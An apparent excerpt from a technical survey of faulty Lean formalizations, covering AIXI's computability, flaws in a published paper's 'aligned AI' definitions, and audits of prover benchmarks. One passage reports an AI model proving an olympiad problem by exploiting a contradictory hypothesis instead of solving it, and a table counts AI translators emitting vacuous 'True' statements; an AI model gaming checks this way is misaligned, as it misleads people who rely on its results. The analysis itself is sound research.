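A time limit gives a more useful theorem. A predictor that simulates any agent for up to k steps, and returns "unknown" if the agent hasn't acted by then, always answers and is right about every agent that acts within k steps. No agent that acts within k steps can run this predictor on itself and do the opposite, because the predictor is provably right about all such agents. The theorem therefore depends on the predictor having more resources than the agents it predicts.

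### One policy for each environment, or one for all

"For every environment, some policy is optimal" has the same form as the hypothesis `acts` above. With environments in place of agents and policies in place of actions, `perfect_predictor` yields a function f such that f(e) is optimal in e for every environment e. This f is not a universal agent, because it receives e as an input instead of having to learn about it.

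Suppose an agent opens one of two doors in each of 100 rounds. The prize is always behind the left door in the first environment and always behind the right door in the second. Each environment has a policy that earns 100 prizes, so classical choice gives a function f that assigns such a policy to each. No single policy earns 100 in both, because its first move can't depend on which environment it is in. A policy that starts with the left door and switches if it finds nothing earns 100 prizes in the first environment and 99 in the second.

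In symbols, `∀ e, ∃ p, Optimal e p` is true and `∃ p, ∀ e, Optimal e p` is false. A theorem about learning needs the second order of quantifiers with a weaker conclusion, such as "p earns at most one prize less than the optimum in e". The first order is still useful if f must be computable from a description of the environment, because the theorem is then about planning, which can be hard.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a single agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in every stochastically computable environment, meaning that its value, averaged over time, converges to the optimal value. The quantifiers are in the order that learning requires, because the agent is fixed before the environment is chosen. The agent is based on Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which is also weakly asymptotically optimal in these environments.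 Leike and Hutter's agent is limit computable, so a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, though nobody may know when the guesses have become good.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Computability is the main thing to study about some agents, such as AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI assigns a positive prior weight to every environment in a large class, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It updates these weights from its observations and picks actions that maximize expected discounted reward.

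Defining AIXI in Lean with `choose` would be legitimate. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an optimal policy exists for every environment in the class if there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded, and the discount factors have a finite sum. So the definition would never fall back on a default. But the existence theorem doesn't show how hard the policy is to compute, which is the paper's subject.

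The proof that no program can compute AIXI resembles the argument about the contrary agent. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, there would be a computable environment that simulates AIXI, gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI assigns this environment some prior weight w > 0. When AIXI acts in it, AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, and its estimate of its future value falls towards 0. Its observations are always consistent with this environment, so the environment's weight stays at least w. AIXI therefore estimates that deviating is worth at least w. Once its estimate for continuing drops below w, its policy is no longer optimal by its own estimates, which is a contradiction.

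Leike and Hutter go on to measure how far from computable AIXI is, using the arithmetical hierarchy. In this hierarchy Δ₁ means computable and Δ₂ means limit computable. Δ₃ means limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about whether programs halt, and Δ₄ requires a stronger oracle still. They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it and it is useless as a guide to practical research. Their upper bounds for agents with an infinite horizon are:

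| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, revised definition of value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, original definition of value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

Computing an exactly optimal policy is one level harder than computing one within ε of the optimum, because of ties. A program can eventually determine which of two different real numbers is larger by computing them more and more precisely, but if they are equal, it may never determine that. Finding a policy within ε of the optimum doesn't require knowing whether they are equal.

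The two definitions of value differ when an environment can end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and continues forever with no further reward. The original definition counts only rewards in histories that never end, so the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts all rewards, and it also lowers the computability level by one. The original pen-and-paper definition didn't match its intended meaning, and neither using `choose` nor proving that an optimum exists would have revealed the mismatch.

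*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) emphasizes that AIXI is also harder to compute than the environments it considers. An environment that contains a second AIXI will therefore generally fall outside the class of environments AIXI considers, and theorems that assume the true environment is in that class won't apply. A Lean author who gets both agents from `choose` could easily miss this. Wyeth and Hutter favour a variant called reflective AIXI, which is at the same level as the environments it considers and has a limit-computable version. They describe its main limitation, that it still has unlimited computing power, as serious.

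### Choice in the axiom list

`#print axioms` cannot single out these theorems. Lean derives the law of excluded middle from choice, so an ordinary proof by contradiction can also put `Classical.choice` in the command's output. The manual calls `Classical.choice` one of three benign axioms.

Most of Mathlib's theorems depend on classical choice. In August 2026, Gonzalgo, a tool by Vince Gonzalez that traces axioms through libraries, found that 66.62% of 437,429 theorems did. Other counts differ because they cover different sets of declarations. *Make mathlib less dependent on choice* (Brasca, 2026) reports about 55% of all declarations, including those in libraries that Mathlib depends on. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports 36% of 471,260 declarations, but 74% of the 42,355 theorems it examines more closely.

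Many of these dependencies have trivial causes. Gonzalez traced some to the tactic `omega`, which brings in choice even for a proof that a − b = 0 exactly when a ≤ b in the natural numbers. According to *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026), writing the number 2 in an arbitrary ring used to depend on choice, and every proof by the tactic `grind` still did. Brasca points out that the axiom list doesn't show whether a theorem needs only excluded middle or the full strength of choice.

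A list without choice proves little either, since the predictor that returns the policy it receives needs no axioms.

Checking whether the agent's definition depends on choice is more informative than checking whether the theorem does. In Roux's thread, Amir Livne Bar-on suggested requiring that the result's central function not depend on choice, even if the proofs about it do. This would catch Carneiro's halting function, because Lean implicitly uses choice to supply the unknown element. It would also reject some harmless functions, such as the reference manual's `nextOdd`, which returns the next odd number. That function compiles and runs, but it depends on all three standard axioms, including choice, because of a proof it contains. The check is of little use for an agent defined with real-valued rewards, because Mathlib's real numbers already depend on choice.

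### Which repair to use

If the problem is that an optimum may not exist, the simplest repair is to replace the function `best` with the relation "p is optimal". A theorem then begins "for every optimal p", and a separate theorem proves that an optimal p exists. The relation also handles ties, because the conclusion must hold for every optimal policy. An author who needs a single policy can break ties with a fixed order on the actions, as Leike and Hutter do, instead of using classical choice.

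The optimality relation alone doesn't help when policy n earns 1 − 1/n, because no policy is optimal and a theorem about "every optimal p" is vacuous. Replacing "optimal" with "within ε of optimal" fixes this, because for every positive ε some policy qualifies. For ε = 0.01, every policy from number 101 onwards qualifies. The same relaxation makes AIXI easier to compute, so it is worth trying first if an exact optimum isn't essential.

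Existence claims about solvers and predictors need to require one computable function that handles all the cases. Leike and Hutter note that if an agent lives for a fixed number of steps, its optimal policy is trivially computable, because only finitely many decisions matter and a program could store them all. They therefore ask whether a single program can take any lifetime as input and return an optimal policy for it. In Lean, `Computable` also requires inputs and outputs that natural numbers can encode, so an author may have to replace real-valued observations with rational ones.

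A computable agent can still be far too slow to run in practice. A program can play perfect chess by searching the whole game tree, so "there is a computable agent that never loses from a winning position" is true but of little practical interest. Bounding time or memory excludes such agents, but the theorem must then include a model of computation, and its proof must show that the agent stays within the bound. This is worth the effort when the result depends on which programs can simulate which others, as with predictors or programs that search for proofs about each other. For a theorem that only compares the values of policies, a bound would add work without making the statement more informative.

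## A published case in expected utility theory

*From Axioms to Algorithms*, a 2025 paper that presents its Lean proof about expected utility as a foundation for AI alignment, contains several of the faults described so far. Most of the paper formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a central result of decision theory. A later section on applications to AI defines an aligned AI system, a learned reward model and a safe exploration policy. A sound proof of the theorem would not make those definitions right. The full code is in a repository and may differ from the printed listings, so a fault in a listing may not appear in the repository.

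### The theorem and its Lean version

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of the theorem in 1947. Take a finite, nonempty set of outcomes. For lotteries p and r over these outcomes, mix(p, r, α) is the lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. Write p ≽ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q, and p ≻ q if it also doesn't find q at least as good as p. The theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, as Thornley's Second Theorem does, and adds two axioms:

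- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: for 0 < α ≤ 1, p ≽ q if and only if mix(p, r, α) ≽ mix(q, r, α).

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q. Any other utility function that represents these preferences has the form au + b with a > 0.

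The proof constructs u by comparing each outcome with gambles between the best outcome and the worst. In the paper's example, the best is a holiday in Paris and the worst is one in a remote village. If the agent is indifferent between Rome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, then Rome has utility 0.7.

In Lean, the paper puts the axioms in a structure called `PrefRel`, where `pref p q` stands for p ≽ q. It splits independence into one field for strict preference and one for indifference, and proves that the pair is equivalent to the usual axiom. It then covers lemmas about mixtures, the existence of u, and the uniqueness of u. For existence, the appendix gives Lean code for the definition of u and some of its properties, then outlines the rest of the proof in words, so the printed code doesn't show whether Lean has checked the final steps.

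### A continuity axiom that only indifferent agents satisfy

The printed continuity field differs from the usual axiom. Whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, it requires weights α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

mix(p, r, α) ≻ q ≻ mix(p, r, β).

The paper presents this version as more precise than the classical one. Its example has two outcomes, and q gives a 60% chance of the better one. The weights 0.7 and 0.5 work.

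The problem arises when q equals p or r. If q equals p, the axiom requires a mixture of p and r, with less than full weight on p, that is strictly better than p. For example, an agent that prefers an apple to an orange would have to prefer some gamble between the two to a certain apple. Independence implies that the certain apple is better than any such gamble, so an agent that satisfies both axioms can't prefer any option to another.

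Here is the argument in Lean, with an arbitrary type L in place of lotteries:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem no_strict_preference {L : Type}
    (pref : L → L → Prop) (mix : L → L → ℝ → L)
    (refl : ∀ p, pref p p)
    (dilute : ∀ p r a, 0 < a → a < 1 →
      pref p r → ¬ pref r p → pref p (mix p r a))
    (continuity : ∀ p q r, pref p q → pref q r → ¬ pref r p →
      ∃ a, 0 < a ∧ a < 1 ∧
        pref (mix p r a) q ∧ ¬ pref q (mix p r a)) :
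    ∀ p r, pref p r → pref r p := by
  intro p r hpr
  by_contra hrp
  obtain ⟨a, h0, h1, _, hno⟩ := continuity p p r (refl p) hpr hrp
  exact hno (dilute p r a h0 h1 hpr hrp)
```

The hypothesis `dilute` means that mixing a worse lottery into p doesn't produce a lottery better than p. The paper proves a stronger version from independence. The hypothesis `continuity` is the half of the printed axiom that concerns α. The conclusion is that p ≽ r always implies r ≽ p, so if preferences are also complete, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries.

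`PrefRel` can be satisfied, but only by a completely indifferent agent. This puts it in the same class as the shutdown conditions that only an agent indifferent to discovering facts could meet. The existence theorem is still true, but trivially, because any constant function represents complete indifference.

The paper's own proof contains a sign of the problem. According to the text, the best outcome gets utility 1. That utility is the weight at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as the best outcome, but the lemma that supplies the weight also proves that it is always less than 1. The two claims can't both be true if the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst.

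Other versions of the axiom avoid this by matching the strength of the premises and the conclusion. Parsert's Isabelle/HOL formalization, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, requires only a mixture exactly as good as q, with a weight from 0 to 1 inclusive, so a weight of 1 works when q is p. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* uses two mixtures, as the Lean paper does, but requires only that one be no worse than q and the other no better.

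Parsert also proves the converse, that every preference for higher expected utility satisfies the axioms. For continuity, the proof rests on the fact that any number between two others is a weighted average of them, if weights of 0 and 1 are allowed. With the Lean paper's axiom, the same proof would fail for any nonconstant utility function. The Lean paper says of preferences based on utility that the authors "checked that they satisfy all axioms", but the theorem it prints covers only independence.

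The theorem itself is not in doubt, and the repair is small. If the axiom assumes p ≻ q ≻ r, the two strict mixtures exist for every expected-utility maximizer. The lemma about weights then needs two extra cases: a weight of 1 if q ties with p, and a weight of 0 if q ties with r. The examples below assume this repair, because without it every "aligned" system is indifferent between a catastrophe and an ordinary day.

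### A safety constraint that every agent meets

The paper's structure for an aligned AI extends `PrefRel` with human preferences, a utility function that represents the AI's preferences, and two requirements. One is a safety constraint. For every lottery p that gives some catastrophic outcome a positive probability, it requires

`∃ q, pref q p`

The constraint requires that some lottery q be at least as good as p. Since p is at least as good as itself, q = p always meets the constraint, even for an AI that values catastrophe above everything else. The paper already has the lemma needed, and `⟨p, PrefRel.refl p⟩` is a complete proof.

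The appendix repeats the same condition, which suggests that the listing isn't missing a clause. It explains the condition as the existence of some other lottery that the AI prefers, but the code doesn't require q to be different or the preference to be strict.

Making the preference strict still leaves the constraint weak. For an expected-utility maximizer, it then requires only that no catastrophic outcome has the highest utility. Suppose a jackpot has utility 10, a catastrophe 9 and an ordinary day 0. The jackpot is strictly better than any lottery that risks the catastrophe, so the AI satisfies the constraint. But if the jackpot isn't available, the AI chooses the catastrophe over the ordinary day.

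The opposite extreme, requiring every lottery without a catastrophe to be strictly better than every lottery with one, is too strong for an agent with a utility function. Let two harmless outcomes have utilities 10 and 0, and let a catastrophe have utility −1,000. A gamble with a 0.1% chance of the catastrophe and otherwise the better outcome has expected utility 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so the AI prefers it to the harmless outcome worth 0. Making the catastrophe worse only lowers the probability below which the AI prefers the gamble. If any catastrophe is possible, the requirement can hold only when all harmless outcomes have the same utility, so theorems that assume it would cover only an AI that is indifferent among those outcomes.

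| Requirement for every lottery p that risks a catastrophe | What it means for an expected-utility maximizer |
|---|---|
| Some lottery is at least as good as p (as printed) | Nothing |
| Some lottery is strictly better than p | No catastrophe has the highest utility |
| Every catastrophe-free lottery is strictly better than p | Catastrophes are worst, and all other outcomes tie |

A reasonable middle course is to require every catastrophic outcome to have lower utility than every harmless one. The AI may still accept a small risk of catastrophe for a large enough gain. How small depends on the numbers, so an author who wants a bound on the risk has to put one in the definition.

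### A deference principle that reverses the human ranking

The other requirement is meant to make the AI respect clear human preferences. Write H(p, r) for "humans prefer p to r", which is how the appendix reads it. The printed principle is

(for every r, H(p, r) → H(q, r)) → `pref p q`.

The condition holds when humans prefer q to everything they prefer p to, so humans find q at least as good as p. But the conclusion is that the AI finds p at least as good as q.

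Suppose there are two outcomes, a good day and a bad day, and humans find one lottery at least as good as another when it gives a good day at least as high a probability. Let p be a certain bad day and q a certain good day. Only p itself ranks at or below p, and it also ranks below q, so the condition holds. The AI must therefore find the bad day at least as good as the good one. It can be indifferent or reverse the human ranking, but an AI that shares the human ranking violates the principle. The result is the same if H is strict preference, because no lottery ranks below p and the condition holds automatically.

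If the bad day is a catastrophe, an AI that assigns utility 1 to the catastrophe and 0 to the good day satisfies the whole structure. It prefers whichever lottery makes the catastrophe more likely. The safety constraint excludes nothing, and the deference principle supports that preference.

The definition would be correct if H(p, r) meant that r is at least as good as p. Everything at least as good as p would then have to be at least as good as q. Since p is at least as good as itself, it would be at least as good as q, and the AI would agree. But on this reading `humanPrefs` and `pref` take their arguments in opposite orders, which the paper doesn't mention. The explanation in the appendix also gives the converse of the code's condition: humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r. So a mistake in the code seems more likely.

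Swapping p and q in the condition repairs the example. If human preferences are transitive, and every lottery counts as at least as good as itself, the corrected principle is equivalent to a simpler one, "if H(p, q) then `pref p q`". But a comment in the listing allows for human preferences that aren't rational, and in that case the two principles can differ. Suppose H is strict and humans have no opinion about some lottery q, so they don't prefer it to anything. The corrected principle makes the AI rank q at the bottom, while the simpler one doesn't constrain how the AI ranks q. The simpler principle has a drawback too, because if humans prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, the AI has to be indifferent between all three.

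### The reward-learning axiom

The paper's reward model is meant to represent what a system has learned from human comparisons. It has two fields, a utility function and a preference relation. By default, the relation compares expected utilities, but Lean uses a field's default only when the field is omitted, so anyone who builds a model can supply a different relation.

The paper then declares an axiom about every such model. Suppose a dataset of preference pairs isn't empty and never contains a pair in both orders, and the model's relation holds for every pair in it. The axiom asserts that the relation is complete and transitive.

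A single pair is enough to refute this. Let the dataset consist of (p, q), for two different lotteries, and let the model's relation hold for p and q in that order and for nothing else. All three conditions are met. Completeness requires the relation to hold between p and itself, and it doesn't. In this simplified version, `true` and `false` stand for the two lotteries:

```lean
structure Model (L : Type) where
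  score : L → ℕ
  pref  : L → L → Prop := fun p q => score q ≤ score p

def onePair : Model Bool where
  score := fun _ => 0
  pref  := fun p q => p = true ∧ q = false

theorem not_complete :
    ¬ ∀ p q, onePair.pref p q ∨ onePair.pref q p := by
  intro h
  have k : (true = true ∧ true = false) ∨
      (true = true ∧ true = false) := h true true
  simp at k
```

The model `onePair` overrides the default, and its relation isn't complete. Applying the paper's axiom to the corresponding reward model gives a proof of `False`.

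A comment in the code describes the test for a nonempty dataset as a simplified measure of coverage, but a stricter coverage condition could prevent the contradiction only if no dataset satisfied it. A dataset that contains no pair in both orders can't contain (p, p), because reversing that pair gives the same pair. So for any such dataset, however large, the relation "this pair is in the dataset" agrees with all the data but isn't complete.

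The problem can be fixed by defining the preference relation from the utility function, with no option to override it. The axiom is then unnecessary, because comparison of real numbers is always complete and transitive. But the resulting theorem would hold whatever the dataset contained, so it would provide no information about learning. Agreement with the data is also a weak condition. It requires only that the model rank p at least as high as q for each pair, so a model that gives every outcome utility 0 agrees with every dataset.

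None of this affects the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the appendix describes it, which doesn't use the axiom.

### Safe exploration without regret

The definition of a safe exploration policy is better. It gives each state a lottery over actions, and one of its fields requires every action with positive probability to have a safety value at or above a threshold. For a given safety function and threshold, only some policies meet this requirement, and anyone who builds a safe exploration policy in Lean has to prove that it does. If every action in some state falls below the threshold, as in a dead end, no such policy exists.

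Another field, `vnm_compliant`, adds no constraint. It requires that comparing lotteries over actions by expected utility be complete and transitive in each state, which is always true. The field doesn't mention the policy, so an agent that always picks the least useful safe action satisfies it, and one that ignored safety would too. The paper then gives a lemma that safe policies preserve the axioms, but its proof just returns this field.

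The test for compliance also omits continuity and independence, and the appendix describes it as a simplified version of the axioms. If the test had included continuity as printed, no policy could have complied in an environment where two actions in the same state have different utilities, and someone would probably have noticed the problem.

The heading of this part mentions bounded regret, and the text refers to a verified regret bound, but the listing doesn't define regret. It also has no state transitions and no learning over time, so it isn't clear what the bound would be about.

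### The stock-market oracle

The last example is supposed to extract a utility function from preferences over four stocks. Its oracle, a function that compares two lotteries, returns `true` for every pair. Since the answer is the same when the lotteries are swapped, the oracle represents indifference, not a preference for the first option as the comment describes.

The paper declares as an axiom that this oracle satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Unlike the reward-learning axiom, this one is true and could be proved briefly. Completeness and transitivity hold because every comparison returns `true`. Continuity and the strict half of independence hold vacuously because they apply only when some comparison returns `false`. The indifference half of independence holds because its conclusion is always true.

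The oracle's continuity condition is the same as in `PrefRel`, so by the earlier argument, any oracle that ever returns `false` violates the conditions. The only oracle that satisfies them is the stub that the paper offers as a stand-in for a real one.

The function that should construct the utilities is also a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. A commented-out line shows sample outputs of 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google, but the printed code would return 0 for all three. These zeros are still correct, because every agent is indifferent under the axioms as printed, and a constant utility function represents indifference.

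### The claims and the kernel

Judging all of this code as finished work would be unfair, because comments label the utility construction and the oracle as placeholders, the coverage test as simplified, and the oracle's compliance as an axiom "for demonstration". A reader of the code would not be misled about those parts. But the prose around the listings is much less careful and refers to several definitions and theorems that the listings don't contain.

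| Part | Claim in the prose | Printed code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | Provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes | A condition that every agent meets |
| Reward learning | Proofs that learned preferences are complete and transitive | An axiom that implies `False` |
| Safe exploration | A verified bound on regret | A real safety condition, but no regret |
| Stock example | A verified path from preference data to utilities | An indifferent oracle and a function that returns 0 |

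The continuity axiom, the safety constraint and the deference principle have no such labels, so a reader has to work through the definitions to find their faults.

The faults described here would not make Lean's kernel reject any of these definitions or the reward-learning axiom. Listing the axioms a theorem depends on would reveal any use of that axiom. Some projects advertise this check. For example, the page for the Lean library *Mathematical finance, formally verified* has a badge that names only the three standard axioms. A project with the faulty continuity field and the empty safety constraint could display the same badge, because both are parts of definitions.

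The kernel can still confirm most of these faults once a person suspects them. Lean can check short proofs that the continuity field excludes every preference, that the safety constraint always holds, and that the reward-learning axiom implies `False`. It can also verify that an AI that wants a catastrophe satisfies the deference principle, but it can't determine whether that is a mistake, because the answer depends on what `humanPrefs` was supposed to mean, which only the English explanation records.

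## Misformalized statements found in benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are collections of Lean statements for testing automated provers, give better evidence of how common such faults are than a single paper can. Each statement is meant to translate a textbook or competition problem, so an auditor can compare the two. Mathematicians usually know the original is correct, so a counterexample to the Lean version nearly always means the translation contains a mistake.

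### Counting faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited FormalMath (problems from olympiad to undergraduate level), miniF2F (olympiad-style problems), ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises), ProverBench (mostly textbook and tutorial examples) and CombiBench (combinatorics). Some of these benchmarks exist in several versions because people have ported, split or corrected them. The audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems.

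Automated checkers, which look for hazards such as a denominator that might be zero, produced 4,833 findings. The paper counts 398 of them (399 in one passage) as mechanically certified because a checker found a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an axiom that the file shouldn't declare. Default values cause many of the others. Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 findings and natural-number subtraction for 796.

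The ratio of 4,833 findings to 10,318 statements, nearly half, is a poor estimate of the share of statements that are faulty. Seven of the 13 benchmark versions are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in different splits. One statement can also set off several checkers. Most findings are only warnings that a checker couldn't prove an expression safe. The researchers labelled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms.

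The number of findings can rise as a benchmark improves. Between an early and a later revision of one miniF2F port, certified issues fell from 13 to 6 and counterexamples from 5 to 0, while total findings rose from 79 to 135.

Taking one version of each benchmark avoids the double counting:

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
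| miniF2F, version 2 | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench looks by far the worst mainly because 199 of its 208 certified issues are declared axioms. Such axioms can be true. The paper's example is that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true because the left side equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. Unlike the reward-learning axiom in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, it doesn't make every statement provable, but a prover can cite it instead of proving it. These 199 axioms are half of the 398 certified issues, so the total depends heavily on whether one counts them.

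### Where faults enter

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by origin, because each kind needs a different repair. Fidelity issues are errors in translating the problem into Lean. Evaluation loopholes let a test accept a proof that shouldn't count, for example because it cites an axiom from the problem file. Maintenance issues come from the source text or from later changes to Lean and Mathlib.

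The taxonomy divides fidelity issues into four groups. Specification errors omit part of the intended statement, and formalization errors misrepresent part of it, for example by using contradictory hypotheses. Another group covers wrong types or definitions, and the last covers pitfalls in Lean's conventions, such as 1/0 = 0.

Some benchmark problems have errors in their original informal statements, which a faithful Lean translation would preserve. For example, a ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x into the equation gives u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u should swap places in the formula.

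A benchmark's definitions can also change between versions. When ProofNet first came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points), so ProofNet used its own. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable on paper, but in Lean a result about one doesn't apply to the other until someone proves them equivalent.

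### A word with period zero

The periodic-word problem mentioned earlier, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, appeared in an old version of CombiBench, and the benchmark has since been corrected. An infinite periodic word in the letters a and b has minimal period N > 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that there are at least n nonempty ubiquitous words.

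The Lean version represents the infinite word as a function W from the integers to a two-element type. It expresses "minimal period N" with two hypotheses, that W repeats with period N and that no natural number N′ < N is a period of W.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, so the second hypothesis applies to N′ = 0 and implies that 0 isn't a period of W. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. A short proof derives the contradiction:

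```lean
example (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (minimal : ∀ N' : ℕ, N' < N →
      ¬ Function.Periodic W (N' : ℤ)) : False :=
  minimal 0 hN (fun z => by simp)
```

An AI model found this contradiction and used it to prove the formalized olympiad problem without reasoning about ubiquitous words. Adding the condition 0 < N′ repairs the statement. Someone formalizing an agent whose shortest repeating cycle has N actions could easily make the same mistake.

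### Truncated subtraction and missing conditions

In problem 5164 of FormalMath, M is the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, while M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. So M is a proper subset of N, which is the intended answer.

The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² is less than 4b, so b² − 4b is 0 and the whole expression is 5. In Lean, N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, which lacks 2, an element of M. This makes N a proper subset of M, so the statement that M is a proper subset of N is false. Using integers would fix the error.

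A missing condition can make a statement far too easy. One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a maximal subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of p.) The usual proof takes p = 13. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, so there is only one, and it is normal. The Lean conclusion is

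`∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal`

which doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312. Taking p = 1 is enough, because the only power of 1 is 1, so the Sylow 1-subgroup contains just the identity, and that subgroup is always normal. The Lean statement is true of every group, whatever its order.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that specification errors typically make a problem easier, which is true when the error omits a condition on an object that the theorem claims to exist. Omitting a hypothesis makes the theorem harder to prove, because it then has to cover more cases. For example, a CombiBench problem asks for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points in the plane include at least 1,991 different points. Its first Lean version was false because it didn't require the 997 points to be distinct, and if they all coincide, there is only one midpoint.

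Lean can also add a variable that the author didn't intend. Voss and Zhu (2025) discussed a ProverBench problem whose intended claim is that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. The Lean version names this sum z, but only inside a hypothesis, so Lean treats the z in the conclusion as a new variable that can be any positive integer. When all the other variables are 1, the sum is 2 and 4kxy − 1 is 3, so the intended claim holds, but setting z = 3 refutes the Lean version. Zhu recommended that whenever an AI model writes the statement, the feature that inserts such variables be switched off. Rute (2025) complained that errors like these turn up in every new benchmark.

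### What corrections do to scores

To measure how misformalized statements affect test scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with certified issues from four benchmarks. The original statements were unprovable, so the two provers they tested solved none of them. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2, so unprovable statements do lower scores. Both provers are small by current standards. The effect would probably be larger for a stronger prover, which would solve more of the corrected problems.

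Statements that are too weak raise scores. Repairing the weakened statements in ProofNet, as the human-corrected version ProofNet# does, lowered provers' pass rates, though the researchers don't report by how much. Inflation from weak statements can partly cancel the effect of errors that lower scores, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are right.

### More than half of ProofNet

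Mechanical checks find only some of the faults. In *Ground False*, An, Min and colleagues (2026) audited 367 ProofNet statements and concluded that 204 (56%) are unfaithful, of which 104 are false and 100 are not false but don't match the original exercise. The checkers in the other audit certified only five issues in the original ProofNet. The two teams may have used different copies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

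An and colleagues classify the errors by provability, logical strength and root cause. The Lean version of the Sylow exercise is provable and too weak, while the one about 997 points is false and too strong. The root cause of both errors is a missing condition.

Researchers also use ProofNet's Lean statements as references for scoring AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean, so errors in the statements distort those scores too. One common method counts a translation as correct if it is provably equivalent to the reference. If the reference is false, a correct translation of a true exercise fails this test, and a wrong translation may pass if it is also false, because any two false statements are logically equivalent.

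When Poiroux and Rute (2024) discussed ProofNet's errors on the Lean forum, Rute suggested that the benchmark should have asked provers to prove or disprove each statement, so that false statements would be fair problems. Poiroux pointed out that ProofNet is also for judging translations, where this change wouldn't help.

The same procedure gave error rates from 4.8% to 60.0% in six other benchmarks. An and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how people selected and checked the statements.

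These percentages depend on judgments that experts can dispute. *Beyond LLM Judge* reports two further defects among the ProofNet statements that An and colleagues had labelled faithful. For *Fyan* (2026), a system that formalizes whole documents, the developers rechecked 300 labelled statements against a single strict criterion and changed 56 of the labels. The criterion requires a Lean statement to restate the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance.

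Auditors can also get the mathematics wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space. The exercise is to prove that there is a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the kernel of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they call essential. However, the Lean statement is true without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, and any complement of the kernel can serve as U. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise, and whether that makes it unfaithful depends on whether a translation may generalize.

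### Empty statements written by AI models

The benchmarks above had already been checked to some extent, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, examined uncorrected AI output. They are formalizing the 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra* and had finished 430 when they wrote the paper. They asked several AI systems to translate all the exercises, then searched the results for eleven suspicious patterns. The table gives the number of times each pattern occurred, with the last two combined.

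| Pattern | GPT-5 | Gemma4 | Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is `True` | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| The answer is a free parameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Placeholder text remains | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A hypothesis is `True` | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The conclusion is `True`, with a finished proof | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| A concept is defined as `True` | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
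| Something exists, with no condition on it | 54 | 6 | 66 | 27 | 2 |
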